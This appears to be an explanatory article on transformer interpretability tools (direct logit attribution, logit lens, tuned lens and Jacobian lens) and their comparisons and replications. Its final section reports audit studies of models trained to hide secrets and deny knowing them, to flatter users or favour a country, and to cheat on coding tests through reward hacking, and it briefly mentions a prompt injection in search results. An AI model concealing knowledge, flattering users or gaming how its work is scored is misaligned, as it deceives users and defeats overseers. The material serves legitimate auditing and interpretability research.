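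The most informative check is to run DLA again after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, and see which attributions changed. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, which disturbs the normalisation scale most. Freezing the normalisation during the ablation removes the error from changes in scale, and path patching can confine the ablation to a single path.

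### Negative scores and the choice of wrong answer

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains L10H7's attribution of about −1.9 on the IOI task as the result of a generally useful behavior, though from the attribution alone the head seems to work against the right answer. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, this makes "love" less likely and "war" more likely.

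McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head does. On ordinary web text, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 suppresses it. The head's negative score is therefore mostly a response to the name movers and is weak evidence of whether the head favours "John".

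L10H7 also contributes to self-repair. L10H7 and L11H10, the two strongly negative heads, had less to suppress when McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the task. DLA captures what L10H7 writes, and McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the model's performance is direct. But inferring the head's purpose from one task would be a mistake. Examining it on ordinary text guards against that, and ablating the earlier heads shows whether its negative score depends on them.

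A component's score also depends on which wrong answer's logit the researcher subtracts. Two of the backup name movers in *Interpretability in the Wild* attend equally to both names and copy both, so their contributions largely cancel when the researcher compares "Mary" with "John". The following made-up example shows how the choice of wrong answer can reverse a ranking of components.

| Head | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to "the" | "Mary" − "John" | "Mary" − "the" |
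|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the correct name's logit is compared with that of "John", head Q seems to contribute the entire logit difference and head P none of it. When the comparison token is "the", P contributes three times as much as Q. Both rankings are correct, because P makes the model predict a name and Q makes it choose the right one. Once a researcher has saved the head outputs, trying another comparison token takes only one more dot product per head.

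## When does the logit lens fail, and do newer lenses replace it?

The logit lens makes sense only if a direction in the residual stream means roughly the same thing at every layer. Residual connections make this more likely but do not guarantee it.

### When a direction changes its meaning

In the toy model, the answer direction is (1, −1). If a late layer flips the sign of the second entry on every prompt, a middle state of (2, 2) becomes (2, −2), and the final reading, ignoring normalisation, is 4. The logit lens gives 2 − 2 = 0 for the middle state, as though the model had no preference. The middle state already encodes the preference, but in different coordinates from the ones the unembedding uses.

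Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found signs of such changes in real models and called them representational drift. They measured how the entries of the residual stream vary together at each layer, then compared layers. The patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and often changed sharply at the last layer. In the open model Pythia 12B, two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison, but the drift remained even after the researchers removed these two entries.

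The lens can also go wrong without any drift. It leaves out the outputs of all later layers, which may have a non-zero average that the unembedding depends on, and omitting that average shifts every reading in the same way. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias that large in the lens, a token's probability may rise from layer to layer because the bias is shrinking, rather than because the layers are adding evidence for that token.

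The logit lens is hardly usable on some models. It gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A*·*h* + *b*)

The matrix *A* converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer, and the vector *b* stands in for the average output of the skipped layers. In the toy example, *A* would flip the sign of the second entry. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only *A* and *b* to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 65 million tokens in total.

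The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and with much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. Removing the directions that most influenced the lens also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately.

The tuned lens was a clear improvement for finding how early a model's prediction can be decoded. It is less clear that the lens shows what a middle layer contains, because it is trained to use any clue to the final answer, including clues the model has not yet used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the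 way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared lower in the ranking, if at all.

For example, suppose one entry of a middle state is either 0 or 2, equally often, and a later component adds 4 whenever the entry exceeds 1. The final value is then 0 or 6. The straight line that best predicts it has a slope of 3, so a fitted map turns the 2 into a 6, of which 4 comes from a component that has not run yet. A map built from derivatives leaves the 2 as it is, because a tiny change to the entry never crosses the threshold and the derivative is therefore 1 at both values.

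Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) makes the same argument for preferring derivatives to regression, but the argument holds only under certain conditions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a version of Stein's lemma to show that the average derivative equals the best linear fit for a smooth function of normally distributed inputs. If the entry in the example were normally distributed and the threshold slightly smoothed, some values would fall on the steep part and raise the average derivative to the slope of the fitted line. A lens built from derivatives can therefore also pick up later computation, and the amount has to be measured.

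### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published such a lens in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the Jacobian of all the later layers together, where Query Lens used one for each block. For layer ℓ,

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average runs over prompts, over positions *t*, and over every position *t*′ from *t* to the end of the prompt. The result is one matrix per layer, and the reading is

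J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*·norm(*J*ℓ·*h*))

where *W* is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. If *J*ℓ is the identity matrix, this is exactly the logit lens. In the toy example *J*ℓ is the sign-flipping matrix, so the J-lens gives the correct reading of 4.

The average includes later positions because a model often computes information well before using it. Nanda explains that in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before the sentence has mentioned a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point, so a lens that measures only next-word predictions may miss it. The J-lens measures whether a word is likely to appear anywhere in the following text, as "basketball" is. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context and leaves the state's typical effect on the model's output.

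Gurnee and colleagues fitted the matrices on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every entry in the residual stream, and each pass serves all layers at once. For the largest GPT-2, with its 1,600 entries, ten prompts would take 16,000 backward passes. The fitting happens only once per model, and each reading then takes one extra matrix multiplication. For some open models, the *jacobian lens* repository on Hugging Face has ready-made matrices.

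### How the three lenses compare

The paper's appendix compares the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether that word was among a lens's top *k* tokens in at least one layer. They did this for a range of *k* and combined the results into a score, which is 1 if the word ranks first in at least one layer for every prompt.

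The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worse than both. It recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. An anonymous online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reran the six tests and also found that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all of them, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on misspelled words.

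Two further tests altered the model's activations. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that word. Swapping one intermediate word for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions, in three models of different sizes. These results are better evidence than the readings alone that the J-lens directions affect the model's output.

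The lenses ranked very differently at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they did not design the J-lens to anticipate the output.

The advantage of the J-lens also depends on depth:

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What the lenses give |
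|---|---|
| 0–33% | None of the three gives meaningful readings |
| About 38–58% | The J-lens begins to find intermediate words, which the logit lens mostly misses |
| About 62–92% | The logit lens also finds them, and its readings approach those of the J-lens |
| Last few layers | All three give the predicted next token |

In the earliest band, the tuned lens's matrix *A* was nearly the identity, and its better predictions came almost entirely from the constant *b*, which is the same for every prompt. A lens can thus predict the next token better than other lenses without getting that advantage from the state it is supposed to interpret.

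Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the J-lens fails in early layers because the model has not yet formed such concepts or because the average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) reports clearer readings in early layers with a modified backward pass, which suggests that the approximation causes at least part of the problem. The J-lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. The comparison does not test this limit, because every intermediate word in the tests is one token long.

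### An outside review and a partial replication

Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, found the comparison persuasive, and would rather use the J-lens than the logit lens in practice, partly because it takes little compute. Ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that with ten prompts, the J-lens already beat the other two at finding intermediate words. Nanda's group fitted it to four prompts on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using eight high-end GPUs.

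According to Nanda, most of the measured gain comes from including future tokens. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens. This weakens the idea that the J-lens does better mainly by correcting for drift, since that correction should also help at the current position. But the score counts a word found at any layer, and intermediate words often remain in the later layers, where the logit lens works well. The test may so understate how much the correction helps in earlier layers, where Gurnee and colleagues did see better readings from the restricted version.

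Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The results for translation and misspelled words replicated. Nanda also counts word association as a success despite poor scores, because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked high. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate word changed the answer, but swapping the answer word always worked better. The two words may have had similar directions, as "France" and "Paris" might, so this result is weak evidence that the lens had found a separate step.

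Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, so he values it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He was particularly impressed that, in one case in the paper, the J-lens showed Claude had internally flagged some search results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack the model's instructions. He would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading.

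Another comparison, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), found a small gap between the lenses in a search for suppressed knowledge in Minerva-7B. The J-lens detected such knowledge on 25 prompts, including all 21 on which the logit lens did, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.125).

### A test on GPT-2

A self-described beginner got the opposite result in September 2026. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and practically tied at the other. In GPT-2 small, the median rank was between 1 and 43 for the logit lens, but in the thousands for the J-lens at early layers.

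A coding error is an unlikely explanation. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced *J*ℓ, and its gradients matched the effects of small changes to the network. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Anthropic used 1,000, but if ten prompts are enough for Claude, too little data is probably not the main reason either. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's early ranks about twentyfold, so how the lens is fitted matters a lot, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

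The main result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, according to Belrose and colleagues, who report that it works reasonably well there. It is harder to explain why the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, since its average over future positions might have been expected to help. However, a concept can influence later text without appearing as a word within five tokens. The test also did not look for known intermediate concepts, and it is unclear whether models this small have many.

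The test's most useful lesson is that a lens can score well without extracting anything from the prompt, by ranking common tokens highly everywhere, since they are often the right answer. For each token, both lenses add the same constant to its logit, from the bias of the final normalisation, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The effect became obvious when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in *J*ℓ. The J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top prediction was one of just nine tokens across all 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Subtracting the constant made both lenses' ranks much worse and left the logit lens ahead.

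For large models, the J-lens is better than the logit lens for finding concepts that the model uses on the way to an answer, especially around the middle of the network. It does not replace the logit lens for following the next-token prediction. Differences between J-lens readings also don't correspond to DLA as logit lens differences do. The J-lens uses a different matrix at each layer, so the difference between readings at two layers reflects both what the components added to the residual stream and the change of matrix.

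### The logit lens in audits

Two studies tested whether the logit lens helps uncover what a model has learned to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a word the model hinted at, an encoded instruction it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then guessed the secret from one response, with or without the top logit-lens tokens from a middle layer. The scores below are percentages of correct guesses, except for the instruction, where they rate how close the best of five guesses came.

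| Questions and evidence | Secret word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, response only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary questions, with logit lens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| Direct questions, response only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct questions, with logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Direct questions, with prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

The logit lens helped in five of the six comparisons, but prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internals, was far better for two of the three secrets. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Almost no method recovered the secret word when the model was questioned directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a question without internally retrieving the word, in which case there is nothing for a lens to find.

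For the encoded instruction, comparing the middle state with the model's input embeddings raised the score on ordinary questions to 48.8, while the logit lens lowered it to 18.5. Both methods use the same state and differ only in the final normalisation and the token vectors they compare it with. The state evidently contained useful information that the unembedding did not reveal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In one condition, the agent could also see logit-lens readings from layer 50 on 50 fixed prompts, at positions where the readings differed strongly from the model's final prediction.

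The readings provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target to continue. Part of the problem was that the agent often failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this when sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

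Neither study included the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues have since given it to an auditing agent. Nanda interprets the results as showing that it did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but poorly at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. He suggests that a single token such as "reward" may be too ambiguous to reveal reward hacking.
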